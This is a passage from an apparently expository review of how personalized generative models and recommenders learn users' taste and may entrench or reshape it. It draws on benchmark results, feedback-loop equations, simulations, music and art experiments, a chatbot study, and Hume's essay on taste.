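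The simulated users also had habits that real people lacked. When GPT-4o held its own conversations, it ranked the first version shown as the best in 45% of trials and the last in only 7%, whereas real people slightly preferred the last. With real people, flattery from the model and agreement from the user also reinforced each other slightly from one turn to the next, but when a simulated user became more flattering, the model became less so. Simulated users are therefore a poor way to test whether a system has followed one person's taste or affected it.

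### When an event implies a new preference

One advantage of simulation for studying change is that researchers can decide exactly when a preference changes. For *HorizonBench*, Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) used language models to write six months of conversations for each of 360 simulated users. A life event changes some of a user's preferences, and the user mentions the event without saying what she now prefers. In one example, a restaurant owner who liked to be encouraged with stories comes to prefer step-by-step plans after a fire and an award. When she later asks for a confidence boost before a radio debate, the model being tested has to choose the most suitable of five replies. One wrong reply tells a story, which she would have wanted before.

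The benchmark has 4,245 questions, of which 59% involve a changed preference. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of the 25 models in the main test, with 52.8%, and ten models scored below the 20% expected from guessing. The scores are low partly because Li and colleagues kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the full history. This removed questions that could be answered from the replies alone.

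All 25 models did worse on changed preferences than on unchanged ones, but the average gap was only 2.7 percentage points (25.1% against 27.9%). When models were wrong about a changed preference, they chose the outdated reply 29.2% of the time, compared with the 25% expected if their errors were spread evenly. Models seem to keep applying old preferences, but most of their errors must have other causes, since they did almost as badly when preferences had not changed.

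Li and colleagues examined the difficulty more closely with two newer models and 200 questions about changed preferences.

| What the model saw | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| All six months of conversation | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Only the relevant conversations | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| The relevant conversations plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |

Removing irrelevant conversations did not help, so the models were not simply failing to find the evidence in a long history. Stating the change helped a lot, which suggests that they often failed to infer it from the event. Even with the change stated, GPT-6 Astra answered half the questions incorrectly. People can usually make this inference. When three annotators saw the old preference and the user's account of the event, a majority chose the intended new preference for 87% of 60 questions. Their task was easier, though,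 because they knew which preference to consider.

Memory tools that search for relevant passages lowered scores. On changed preferences, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 52.1% with the full history and 42.2% with ten passages chosen by keyword search. A conversation about a fire contains no words about how someone likes to be encouraged, so a search for that preference misses it. The model scored 42.8% when given only the ten most recent messages.

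Li and colleagues followed 160 people for 13 weeks to decide how often events should change preferences. Every two weeks, participants described an event they were planning and rated six preferences it might affect, then rated the same six again two weeks later. For 17.5% of the 470 events that took place or were under way, two to five of the six preferences shifted by at least three points on a seven-point scale.

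Noise could account for much of that figure. If each rating had a 13% chance of moving three points for no lasting reason, independently of the others, about 18% of events would meet the same standard without having any effect. Random variation of a little over one point in each rating would be enough to produce that 13% chance. The estimate leaves out events that people delayed or canceled, but the dataset records them, so researchers could check whether preferences moved less when the event had not happened. The group was also unusual, since 87% worked in data annotation or AI training and nearly all were under 40.

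A creative model could use events more cautiously than HorizonBench requires. If Nora mentions that she has moved in with a jazz musician, the system can increase its uncertainty about her taste rather than guess that she now likes jazz. Adding 0.5 to the uncertainty in the Kalman filter would raise the gain for her next rating from 0.095 to about 0.38. Her ratings would then show whether her taste had changed and in which direction.

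## How a model and its user's taste can change each other

The methods for tracking a user's taste treat changes in it as independent of the system. Wei and colleagues instead give equations for a feedback loop in which the system's output also changes the user's taste.

### The parts of the loop

In each round, a generative model produces a mix of works. Let p(x) be the share of its output that is of kind x, such as jazz. A user sees K works at a time and chooses one. Her liking for a work is again a weighted sum, w · φ(x), where φ(x) is the work's list of features, scaled to have a length of 1 as a vector. The probability that she chooses work x is

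P(x) = e^(τ w·φ(x)) / (sum of e^(τ w·φ) over the K works)

The number τ sets how consistent her choices are. With two works, this is the Bradley–Terry rule.

The platform then trains the next version of the model on the chosen works. It may mix in reference data, a fixed collection from outside the loop, such as music made by people:

new p(x) = (1 − η) × p_ref(x) + η × p(x) × H(x)

Here η is the share of the training data that comes from users' choices, and p_ref is the mix of kinds in the reference data. H(x) is the factor by which users' choices multiply the share of kind x. When users choose from very many works at once, H(x) is e^(τ w·φ(x)) divided by its average over the model's whole output.

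Finally, exposure to the new output moves the user's taste:

w ← (1 − β)w + βφ̄(p)

φ̄(p) is the average feature vector of the new output, and β is the fraction of the way that the user's weights move toward it in each round.

### How a small lead grows

Suppose every song the model makes is either jazz, with features (1, 0), or pop, with features (0, 1). It starts with equal shares of both and trains only on the songs Nora chooses, so η = 1. Nora slightly prefers jazz, with weights of (0.55, 0.45), and chooses from many songs at a time. Let τ be 1 and β be 0.1.

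In the first round, her choices multiply the odds of jazz by e^(0.55 − 0.45), or about 1.105, which raises its share from 0.5 to 0.525. Her weight on jazz then falls slightly, from 0.55 to (0.9 × 0.55) + (0.1 × 0.525), or about 0.547, because the output is more balanced than her taste. If she chose between only two songs at a time, the share of jazz would rise to only 0.512, because half of the pairs would contain two songs of the same style.

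| Round | Jazz share of output | Nora's weight on jazz | Jazz share if her taste stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.525 | 0.547 | 0.525 |
| 2 | 0.549 | 0.548 | 0.550 |
| 3 | 0.572 | 0.550 | 0.574 |
| 5 | 0.622 | 0.561 | 0.622 |
| 10 | 0.792 | 0.629 | 0.731 |
| 15 | 0.955 | 0.742 | 0.818 |
| 20 | 0.997 | 0.843 | 0.881 |

The last column shows that the model would end up making almost nothing but jazz even if Nora's taste never changed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024) proves more generally that when a model trains only on outputs chosen according to a fixed preference, the average score of its output rises to the maximum and the variation in scores disappears. If Nora's taste drifts too, jazz reaches 99% after 18 rounds instead of 46. But drift alone would not entrench her taste, because if the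 model kept making half jazz and half pop, her weight on jazz would slide back toward 0.5.

We can work out how fast the lead grows. Let L be the natural logarithm of the jazz share divided by the pop share, and let D be Nora's weight on jazz minus her weight on pop. Each round adds D to L. While the lead is small, the gap between the two shares is about L/2, so the drift rule gives

new L = L + D

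new D = 0.9D + 0.05 × (new L)

Adding four times the second line to the first gives

new L + 4 × (new D) = 1.2 × (L + 4D)

The combined lead, L + 4D, therefore grows by 20% a round and doubles about every four rounds. Other positive values of τ and β change the rate, but an even split is always unstable.

The sign of the combined lead also predicts which style will win. Suppose Nora starts with the same weights but the model starts with 30% jazz and 70% pop. L is then −0.85 and 4D is 0.4, so the combined lead favors pop even though she prefers jazz. After three rounds her weights favor pop, and after 20 rounds the model makes 99.8% pop. Under the same equations, a model that starts out balanced entrenches Nora's taste, while one that leans strongly enough toward the other style reshapes it.

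### What the proof and the experiments cover

Wei and colleagues prove that, without reference data, the loop has an end state for every kind of work, in which the model makes only that kind and the user's taste matches it, and that the loop will reach such a state if it starts close enough. For styles with nothing in common, like jazz and pop here, and with τ = 1 and many candidates, the proof applies only when one style makes up more than 87.5% of the output and the user's weights are within 0.25 of that style's features. Nora's loop first meets both conditions in round 19. The proof therefore covers only the last stage, and the finding that a small lead can end in lock-in comes from running the equations.

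A model that locks in to one kind of work may still make different songs. If two songs have identical features, the user's choices cannot favor either, so the model can go on making both.

Wei and colleagues experimented with image and text generators. For images, they used CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes such as airplanes, cats and frogs. In each of 20 rounds, a generator made 10,000 images, a program simulating the user selected 5,000, and the researchers trained the generator further on those. When the simulated user began by liking only airplanes, the share of airplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95%. When it liked only cats, most of the output became cats. The researchers also trained GPT-2, a small language model, with AG News, a collection of news texts. A simulated preference for sports raised the share of sports stories above 90% within ten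 rounds.

The experiments used simulated users, so they did not measure how far real people's taste drifts. A classifier identified what each image or text showed, and the drift rule updated the simulated user's preferences. Wei and colleagues set β at 0.01 in the main experiments, so the preferences could barely move. Even if the simulated user had never seen another airplane, its weight on airplanes would have fallen only from 1 to 0.82 in 20 rounds. The results are mainly evidence of what happens when a model trains on choices made with a strong, nearly fixed preference.

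The generators also changed more slowly than the equations predict. At the experiments' setting of τ = 5, airplanes should have risen from 10% to about 94% of the output in one round. In a second image generator, they reached only 58% to 59% after ten rounds in each of three runs. The equations assume that a retrained model reproduces its training mix exactly, and Wei and colleagues acknowledge that real training falls short of this.

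### Reference data as a stabilizer

With enough reference data, the loop has a single stable outcome wherever it starts. Wei and colleagues prove this for

η(L_p + 2L_w) < 1

where L_p = 2e^(2τ)(2 + e^(2τ)) and L_w = 2τe^(4τ). These are upper limits on how much one round of choosing and retraining can amplify a difference in the model's output or in the user's taste. With τ = 1, L_p is about 139 and L_w about 109, so η must be below 0.0028. More than 99.7% of the training data would have to be reference data. With τ = 5, as in the experiments, user-chosen works could make up less than one ten-billionth of the training data.

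Meeting this condition guarantees stability, but much less reference data can be enough. In the example with jazz and pop, the loop returns to an even split if slightly more than a third of the training data is evenly split reference music. With a fifth, whichever style gets ahead settles at about 81% of the model's output. In the image experiments, 90% reference data kept all ten classes close to equal, and 50% held airplanes at around half of the output.

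This kind of stability is a drawback for a personalized model. If the outcome is the same wherever the loop starts, the user's original taste has no lasting influence. When half of the training data is split evenly between jazz and pop, Nora's weights drift to (0.5, 0.5), just as they would if she had first preferred pop. Whoever chooses the reference data influences both what the model makes and what the user comes to like.

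Wei and colleagues use this influence to protect kinds of work that would otherwise disappear. In one test, they wanted frogs, horses, ships and trucks each to keep at least 8% of the output. Their method gave each class about 24% of the reference data, which made up a third of the training set, so the reference data alone supplied the required 8%. After 20 rounds, the four classes had shares of 8.4% to 11.3%. With an evenly split reference set that made up half of the training data, their shares were only 5.9% to 7.7%.

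A milder condition is enough for stability if taste doesn't drift. Zhao, Fu and Pham (2025), in *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation*, assume that preferences vary between people and from moment to moment but have no lasting trend. They prove that the loop is stable if the share of reference data is above 1 − 1/K, where K is the number of works a user chooses among. The share must therefore be more than half for two works and more than 90% for ten. The reference data can come from the initial model, so a personalized system could mix in songs from the general model it started with.

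Zhao and colleagues find that, without reference data, small changes in people's scores can alter the final result. The model in the example would eventually make only jazz with fixed weights of (0.501, 0.499) and only pop with (0.499, 0.501).

### Does exposure always attract?

The drift rule moves a person's taste toward whatever the model makes, whether or not she likes it. It leaves out satiation, so more exposure never lowers her liking, although repetition often makes people like a single work less. Other rules lead to different outcomes.

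Curmei and colleagues simulated three psychological effects separately. In their equation for one of these, mere exposure, a person's taste moves a fixed fraction of the way toward each item they see, which is close to the drift rule. Taste settled on the item with the highest predicted rating when the recommender always picked that item, but it kept wandering when the recommender usually picked highly rated items and sometimes tried others. Taste therefore locks in only if the system keeps showing the same thing; attraction to familiar things is not enough by itself.

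Simulated operant conditioning, in which behavior changes according to its rewards, made taste move in cycles. Taste shifts toward an item that is better than the person has come to expect and away from one that is worse. Nora would hear a surprisingly good jazz song and like jazz more, so the system would play more of it. Her expectations would rise until an ordinary song disappointed her, and her interest would then fade almost to nothing. Later, with lower expectations, she could be pleasantly surprised again, perhaps by another style. Curmei and colleagues found no evidence of such cycles in the psychological research they reviewed, so their equation may be wrong.

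Hedonic adaptation is a return to a personal baseline after a change. In the simulation, it brings taste back to the baseline whatever the system shows, so by itself it would rule out any lasting change caused by the system. Adding it to mere exposure made taste drift less. Curmei and colleagues did not fit any of the three equations to real users, so the simulations can't show which effect dominates in practice.

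Rossi, Polderman and Frasca (2018), in *The closed loop between opinion formation and personalised recommendations*, combine attraction with a permanent anchor, although they model opinions about a news issue instead of taste. A reader's new opinion is a weighted average of her initial opinion, her current opinion and the position of the latest article. If the three weights are a, b and c, and every article takes position 1, her opinion eventually settles at

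(a × initial opinion + c) / (a + c)

If a user's initial opinion is 0.1 and the weights a and c are equal, her opinion settles at 0.55. The recommender makes her opinion more extreme, but where it settles still depends on where it started. In the simulations, more random recommendations made opinions less extreme but also led to fewer clicks.

An anchor like this would let a model lock in without its user doing the same. Wei and colleagues note that their end states hold under other drift rules as long as taste stops changing once it matches the model's output, but a permanent pull toward a baseline breaks that condition. Nora's model, for example, could end up making only jazz while she still wanted some pop.

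In Dean and Morgenstern (2022), *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, people move toward works they like and away from works they dislike. After each work, the weights become

w + h(w · φ)φ

rescaled to a length of 1, where h is the size of the step. At the very start, Nora's weights were −1 for complexity and 2 for a steady beat, which rescale to about −0.45 and 0.89. A piece that was all complexity, with features (1, 0), would score −0.45, and each hearing would put her off complexity further. Wei and colleagues' rule would instead make her like it more.

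A steady pop song with some rich harmony might have features (0.5, 0.87) and would score 0.55. If h is 0.1, Nora's weight on complexity would turn positive after 11 hearings of that song, and the piece she used to dislike would then start to attract her. Under this rule, a system can't make Nora like complex music by repeating what she dislikes, but it can by playing songs like this one, which she already enjoys.

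Dean and Morgenstern show that this makes it almost trivial to please someone, because a system can repeat any work the person likes even slightly until they love it. They therefore also study how to keep a person's taste where it is, by showing a mix of works whose effects on it cancel out. Under Wei and colleagues' rule, a steady output of 55% jazz and 45% pop would keep Nora's taste unchanged, because its average features equal her weights.

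Novelty may also prevent runaway interest. In *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019) assume that a person's interest in an item rises whenever she clicks on it and falls whenever she ignores it. Her interest then rises or falls without limit. A system that predicts clicks accurately and always shows the top items speeds this up. Exploration usually slows it, and a steadily growing supply of new items can prevent it. Curmei and colleagues object that unlimited interest in one kind of content is implausible. New songs would also fail to prevent runaway interest if Nora responds to jazz as a style, because each new jazz song would then act on the same interest.

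Satiation works against lock-in, at least when a system accounts for people tiring of what they see repeatedly. *Rebounding Bandits for Modeling Satiation Effects* (2020) shows that the best policy is to rotate through several options when they are equally good and people tire of each one, and recover, in the same way.

### One person with a private model

Wei and colleagues use a single w for the average taste of many people who share a model. With one person, chance matters more. Suppose Nora chooses 20 songs before her model updates. In the first round of the example, she picks jazz with a probability of 0.525, so she has about a 33% chance of picking more pop than jazz. The loop could then amplify a lead that arose by chance. Wei and colleagues leave open how random exposure affects which kind of work comes to dominate.

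A private model is also unlikely to be its user's only source of music. Suppose it supplies a tenth of what Nora hears, and the rest is half jazz and half pop. Even if the model made nothing but jazz, 55% of what she heard would be jazz, and the drift rule would hold her weight on jazz at 0.55, where it began, because outside listening limits drift in her taste as reference data does in the model.

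Many personalized systems leave the generator fixed. Bai and colleagues' method, for example, steers a fixed image generator with a person's estimated weights. The output then depends on the person's current weights, and one style's lead in the output does not compound from round to round. Suppose a fixed generator makes equal amounts of jazz and pop without steering, and steering multiplies the odds of jazz by e^(gD), where g is the steering strength and D is again the gap between Nora's weights. Assume the system always knows her weights exactly.

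With g = 1 and weights of (0.55, 0.45), 52.5% of the output is jazz. That is more balanced than her taste, so exposure moves her toward an even split. With g = 5, 62% of the output is jazz, which moves her further toward jazz until both her weight on jazz and its share of the output reach about 99%. The dividing line in this example is g = 2. If exposure increases liking, a system entrenches a person's taste when its output is more one-sided than that taste. Strong steering does this even when the system has learned the person's taste correctly.

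Private models could also make people's tastes less alike. When jazz fans and pop fans train one shared model, its output pulls both groups toward the same mix. If each person has a private model instead, each group may move further toward the music it already prefers. Private models would probably still pull people somewhat toward the average, because they often start from the same generator and use other people's preferences to fill gaps in the evidence about one person's taste.

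### Narrowing and convergence in simulated recommenders

In two simulations of recommenders, whether users became more alike depended on the algorithm. Both used shared models that recommend existing products, so their results apply more to shared systems than to private generators.

*A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) used the Amazon purchases of 2,191 people as the starting point for simulating two years of shopping with seven recommenders. The simulation retrained the recommenders every month and varied how often shoppers followed the recommendations. When shoppers followed them more often, each person's purchases became more evenly spread across kinds of product. For most recommenders, however, all shoppers' combined purchases became more concentrated on a few popular kinds.

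LightGCN, which learns from the network of users and products, increased similarity between shoppers by up to 110%. When shoppers always followed its recommendations, it recommended only the 20 most popular kinds of product. NeuMF, a neural network whose predictions were the most accurate of the seven models, reduced similarity by up to 33%.

In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) used a language model to simulate thousands of Amazon customers. In each of 15 rounds, every simulated customer picked one of five recommended products, and the researchers then retrained the recommender. Every five rounds, the language model revised a written profile of each customer's interests. Two of the four recommenders were generative, which here means they generate the code of a product already in the catalog.

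The table gives the average overlap between two customers' recommendations in the last round. Identical lists score 1, and two lists with one product in common score about 0.11.

| Recommender | Method | Office products | Toys and games |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | Scores products | 0.223 | 0.050 |
| Mamba4Rec | Scores products | 0.138 | 0.037 |
| TIGER | Generates product codes | 0.108 | 0.014 |
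| OneRec | Generates product codes | 0.064 | 0.057 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that generative recommenders are generally less likely to make users alike. That holds for office products, but for toys and games, OneRec had the most overlap between users of the four recommenders tested. Over time, each person's list covered a narrower range of product categories in most cases, and all four recommenders concentrated more on popular products.

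The simulations seem to disagree about whether individuals' habits narrow, but they measured different things. Barlacchi and colleagues compared shoppers who often followed recommendations with those who rarely did, and measured how evenly each person's purchases were spread over the kinds of product they had bought. Someone who bought the same 20 popular products equally often would look varied by this measure. Yang and colleagues counted the categories in each list of recommendations and compared later lists with the first.

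Neither simulation shows how much real people's tastes would change. Barlacchi and colleagues' simulated shoppers choose according to popularity, past purchases and chance, and have no taste weights that exposure could change. Yang and colleagues' simulated customers can revise their interests, but the researchers did not check the simulated behavior against that of real customers and ran each setup only once.

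A recommender may be changing its users' tastes even when variety increases. Curmei and colleagues designed one that shows only items in the direction the user's taste has just moved. It drove a simulated user's taste around in circles under their mere exposure rule. It also achieved higher ratings and more varied consumption than the standard method, which offers the best possible balance of the two when taste is fixed. A company that judged its recommenders only by ratings and variety would choose the one designed to keep its users' tastes moving.

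## What experiments show about recommenders and AI systems changing taste

Only studies of people can show whether a system changes its users' taste, because simulations can only show how it might. These studies measure three things: what people consume, how they rate it, and what they still like after they stop using the system. Suppose Nora usually plays jazz, but her music service fills her home page with folk. She plays more folk because it is the easiest thing to click, and she rates the songs highly because she sees the service's prediction that she will love them. A month after canceling her subscription, she is back to playing jazz. Her listening and ratings changed for a while, but her taste stayed the same.

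### Ratings that follow the number on the screen

Many services show a predicted rating next to each item. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* reports three laboratory experiments on whether that number affects the rating a person gives later. In two of them, people rated television programs immediately after watching them, and their ratings moved toward the number they had seen. The ratings moved more when the researchers shifted the number more, and the relationship was roughly linear. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they seem to have treated the number as information about the program.

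Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues call this effect "preference pollution" in *Recommender systems, ground truth, and preference pollution*. They point out that companies use the same ratings to check the accuracy of their predictions and to train the next version of the system.

Suppose a service that tracks taste predicts that Nora will rate folk songs 4 out of 5, but she would give them a 3 if she saw no prediction. Seeing that prediction moves her rating 30% of the way toward it, so she gives a 3.3. The service records an error of 0.7 instead of 1, which makes it look more accurate than it is and slows its corrections. A Kalman filter with a gain of 0.095 would normally halve its error in about seven ratings, but with this pull it needs about ten. In this example, preference pollution only delays the discovery of Nora's taste, because each new prediction is slightly lower than the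 last and the service still gets to 3 in the end.

Recommendations affect more than ratings. *Effects of Online Recommendations on Consumers’ Willingness to Pay* reports an experiment in which randomly assigned recommendations changed how much people would pay for digital songs, even after the researchers accounted for people's preferences and demographics. But people may pay more for a song because they trust the recommendation, without enjoying the song any more. The television experiments also can't show a lasting change, since viewers rated each program right after it ended.

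### Six weeks with a new genre

Liang and Willemsen (2022), in *Exploring the longitudinal effects of nudging on users' music genre exploration behavior*, tested whether a nudge could lead people further from their usual music. A nudge steers a choice without removing options. Spotify users picked one of 13 genres to explore in four sessions over six weeks. The study included 338 people who completed at least two sessions, and 251 of them completed all four.

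The nudge was the starting playlist. Liang and Willemsen scored each track in the chosen genre with the formula

score = w × (match to the person's taste) + (1 − w) × (how typical the track is of the genre)

Participants were randomly assigned a starting playlist that either stayed close to their existing taste (w = 0.8) or was more typical of the genre (w = 0.2). From the second session on, they set w themselves with a slider.

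In the second session, people who had started with the more typical playlist set w about 0.08 lower than the others, but this difference faded in later sessions. Satisfaction did not change noticeably from one playlist to the next, but the share of people who said they had played a playlist at least twice fell from about 86% for the first to 55% for the third.

Liang and Willemsen also looked at the tracks each person played most on Spotify. They averaged four audio features of these tracks, such as energy and danceability, and measured how far the result was from the average for the chosen genre. Over the six weeks, this distance fell by 0.034. Each feature runs from 0 to 1, so the change is like moving a single feature by about 3% of its range.

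Even this small change may not have come from the tool. Everyone in the study used it, and Liang and Willemsen acknowledge they can't rule out other causes. The tool also put the genres furthest from each person's taste at the top of its list, so noise could explain some of the decline, as it could for the highest and lowest ratings of Picasso's paintings.

The random assignment of starting playlists allows a fairer comparison. People's top tracks moved further toward the genre if their first playlist was more typical of it. But people saved the playlists to their own Spotify accounts, so playing them could have put those songs among their top tracks. Consistent with this, the change was smaller for people who used Spotify almost every day, whose other listening would have diluted the playlists' effect. Liang and Willemsen took the final measurement at the start of the last session, when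 people were still using the tool. The results are therefore evidence of a small change in what people listened to, but they don't show whether any liking for the genre lasted.

### Four weeks of electronic music

Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo (2022), in *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners*, checked what happened after the recommendations stopped. They recruited 110 people in Italy, Portugal and Spain who did not listen to electronic music very often, and analyzed data from the 94 who took part regularly. Participants heard no mixes for the first four weeks, a three-minute mix every weekday for the next four, and no mixes for the last four. One group heard a different kind of electronic music each time, 20 in all, while the other heard only trance.

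After each mix, participants rated it from −2 to 2 and could open a playlist of the full tracks. Before, during and after the four weeks of listening, they also said how often they would be open to an hour of electronic music.

| Outcome | Varied music | Trance only |
|---|---|---|
| People opening the playlist (median session) | 15 | 9 |
| Playlist views (median session) | 11.5 | 3.5 |
| Sum of the group's ratings (median session) | 9 | 13 |
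| Open to an hour a week or more, at the start | 73% | 76% |
| Open to an hour a week or more, four weeks after the last mix | 86% | 82% |

The varied group explored more of the music but seemed to like it slightly less. With 45 people in one group and 49 in the other, the sums come to only about 0.2 and 0.3 points per person. This difference in liking could easily be chance (p = 0.10), but the difference in exploration is much clearer. A service would choose the varied music if it judged recommendations by clicks, but would have a weak reason to choose trance if it judged them by ratings.

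Openness to electronic music rose slightly in the two groups combined over four weeks of listening, but four weeks later it was no longer significantly higher than at the start. In their abstract, Porcaro and colleagues credit diversity with increasing openness, but they found no significant difference between the groups. The varied group's gain of 12 percentage points amounts to five or six people. On the full scale from 0 to 5, the groups differed by only 0.09 points at the end, with a standard error of 0.26, so the study could have missed a real difference of half a point in either direction. It also lacked a control group that heard no music, so even the temporary rise might have come from taking part in a study about electronic music.

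Participants believed they had changed more than this. In a survey at the end of the study, they rated their appreciation of electronic music at 3.67 out of 5 and recalled it as 3.07 before the study. The earlier figure relies on memory, and someone who thinks a month of listening should have had an effect may remember liking the music less than they did.

One change that did last was in people's beliefs about the genre. At the start, 79% of the varied group disagreed that electronic music mostly uses acoustic instruments. After hearing the mixes, only about half disagreed, and the figure was much the same four weeks later. The trance group's answers stayed fairly stable. In the weighted sum, people in the varied group had revised their idea of the features x that electronic music can have, while their weights w may have stayed the same. This could still affect what they choose, because someone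 who likes acoustic instruments now has a reason to try a genre she used to rule out.

### When people know that AI made the picture

Studies of AI-made art have an extra difficulty, because people rate a picture differently when they believe AI made it. Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, measured this in an online experiment with 470 people in the United States. They randomly assigned 316 participants to see one of three pictures made with the image generator Midjourney, and the other 154 to see no picture. About half of those who saw a picture read that AI had made it, and the rest read that it was by a human artist, whom the researchers had invented.

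On a scale from 1 to 7, average appreciation was 4.32 for pictures credited to AI and 4.93 for the same pictures credited to a person, a difference of 0.47 standard deviations. If we picked one participant at random from each group, the one who saw the pictures credited to a person would have the higher score about 63% of the time.

Seeing a picture credited to AI had no significant effect on whether people accepted AI as an artist, felt threatened by it or thought well of careers in art. Among people who saw the AI credit, those who appreciated the picture more were also more accepting of AI as an artist (a correlation of 0.49). People who already accepted AI artists may have been readier to enjoy the picture, so the correlation doesn't show that enjoying it made anyone more accepting. Each person saw only one picture once, so the experiment didn't test the effect of seeing AI art for weeks.

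The meta-analysis *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025) found that people generally respond less favorably to art when they know AI was used to make it. The average effect was small for emotion and evaluation, based on 27 studies, and moderate for knowledge and meaning, based on 26. The effect varied with the audience's age and the art's style, and much of the variation between studies remained unexplained.

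The effect of knowing that a picture is AI-made is easy to confuse with the effect of exposure to AI-made pictures. Suppose people rate some unlabeled pictures, use an image generator for a month, and then rate similar pictures that they now recognize as AI-made. If exposure raises their ratings by 0.3 points and knowing the source lowers them by 0.6, their ratings fall by 0.3. Researchers who ignored the effect of knowing the source would wrongly conclude that exposure made people like the style less.

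Giving every picture the same label in both sessions would remove part of this problem. But a month with a generator might also make people less prejudiced against AI art, which would raise their ratings even if they liked the style no more than before. To detect this, researchers could randomly credit some pictures to AI and others to people in both sessions. A weaker prejudice would raise ratings mainly for the pictures credited to AI, whereas a new liking for the style would raise them for both.

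Repetition could also affect whether people think a human made a picture. In the experiments where repetition didn't change how much people liked AI-generated landscapes, Smith also asked them how likely it was that a human had made each image. She told participants that some of the images were by digital artists, although AI had made all of them. In the experiment with 88 people, participants rated images they had seen three times as more likely to be human-made than new ones, by about 0.15 standard deviations. In the replication with 303 people, the difference was 0.03, which Smith treated as practically zero.

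Even if the original result had held up, the effect on liking would have been small. In the larger experiment, people tended to like images more when they thought a human had made them (a correlation of 0.38). If that connection were entirely causal, making images seem 0.15 standard deviations more human-made would raise liking by only about 0.06 standard deviations.

### Five days with a personalized chatbot

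*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examined how people respond to a personalized language model. It concerned relationship advice, not aesthetic taste, but its design would also suit a study of taste. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three chatbots: one that had no information about them, one that used summaries of their earlier conversations, and one that used a profile based on a survey. The analysis covers 992 people who talked with their chatbot for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five days.

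People felt closer to the chatbot each day, by an average of 0.15 points (0.19 standard deviations). They also came to find it more competent and useful. These ratings rose about as fast with the generic chatbot as with the personalized ones, although people clearly noticed the personalization. Without the generic version, the researchers could easily have mistaken the growing closeness for an effect of personalization. A similar study of a music generator would also need a generic version, because people might warm to any generator as they get used to it.

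Personalization did affect how often people shared personal details. They shared more often as the days went on, and the increase was faster with the chatbot that remembered earlier conversations. But people who used that chatbot did not report opening up more than people who used the others. People's reports can differ from their behavior here too, as they did with the electronic music playlists.

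After the first conversation, people were also less inclined to follow advice from either personalized chatbot, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. The chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on, so stored information about the user can't explain its result. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that its instructions to personalize answers may be the cause. A fair test of personalization therefore has to keep everything else about the systems the same.

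Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study can't separate the effect of repeated conversations from that of answering the same questions every day. It also ended with the fifth conversation, so it doesn't show how long any of the changes lasted.

### Testing a generator's effect on taste

None of these studies measured people's taste before and after they spent weeks using a generator that was learning it. A music experiment could do this by randomly assigning people to four groups for eight weeks.

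| Group | What people hear |
|---|---|
| Learning generator | Songs fitted to their taste, with the fit updated after every choice |
| Fixed generator | Songs fitted to the first estimate of their taste |
| Random style | Songs from the same generator, mostly in a style picked by lottery |
| No generator | Whatever they would normally play |

Comparing the fixed generator with no generator would show whether hearing songs fitted to a person's taste entrenches it. Comparing the learning generator with the fixed one would show whether the feedback loop adds anything. The lottery would test whether the generator can reshape taste. If people who drew folk came to like new folk songs more than people who drew another style did, the generator would have moved their taste in a direction unrelated to where it started.

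To measure taste, the researchers would ask people to choose between pairs of unfamiliar songs by human musicians, showing the same information about every song and no predicted ratings. People would take the test twice before the eight weeks, to measure noise, then on the last day, a month later and six months later. The researchers would also record what people played on other services, to separate changes in consumption from changes in taste.

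The experiment would need about 390 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, at the usual 5% significance level. If scores before and after had a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the earlier scores would reduce this to about 200 per group, or 800 people in all, before allowing for dropouts. Without that adjustment, groups the size of Porcaro and colleagues' would give an 80% chance of detecting only differences of about 0.6 standard deviations or more.

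The tests after the break would be the most informative. If the groups differed on the last day but not a month later, the generator would have temporarily changed what people felt like hearing. If a difference appeared only after the break, satiation had probably masked a gain in liking. A difference that remained after six months would be good evidence that the generator had changed people's taste.

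## Which changes in taste a personalized model should serve

An experiment that retested people after a break could show that a generator had given Nora a lasting liking for jazz, but not whether the change was good for her. Engineers have to take a position on that when they decide what a model should maximize, because serving her old taste will produce different music from serving her new one. Philosophers have disagreed since the eighteenth century about when a changed taste is better than the old one, and when it is at least as much the person's own.

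### Practice, comparison and natural liking

Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, argues that some changes in taste are improvements. At first, a "flutter or hurry of thought" keeps people from noticing how the parts of a work fit together. Practice clears this up, and comparison with better works shows people that what they used to admire was ordinary. Hume illustrates fine perception with a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men taste wine from a barrel, and one detects a hint of leather and the other of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. For Hume, the standard of taste is the shared verdict of critics who have good sense, fine perception, practice, wide comparison and no prejudice.

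By this standard, Nora's taste after her jazz course deserves more weight than her taste before it if she now hears more in the music. A generator that made only one style could give her plenty of practice with it, but she would have little to compare it with, so Hume would have less reason to call her new liking an improvement.

One difficulty with using the critics' verdict as the standard is that Nora could skip the listening and adopt their favorites. Nguyen, in *Autonomy and Aesthetic Engagement*, points out that people want their judgments of art to be correct but also expect each other to reach them through their own efforts, without deferring to experts. A generator that followed the critics would not suit someone who wants to decide for herself.

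An immature taste may also be a necessary step toward a better one. On the blog Aesthetics for Birds, a writer named Bence no longer thinks much of some works he loved as a teenager, including the film *Blow-up*. Without that early enthusiasm, he says, he would probably not have learned enough about art to criticize them. A system that had offered him only what experts admire might have put him off art altogether.

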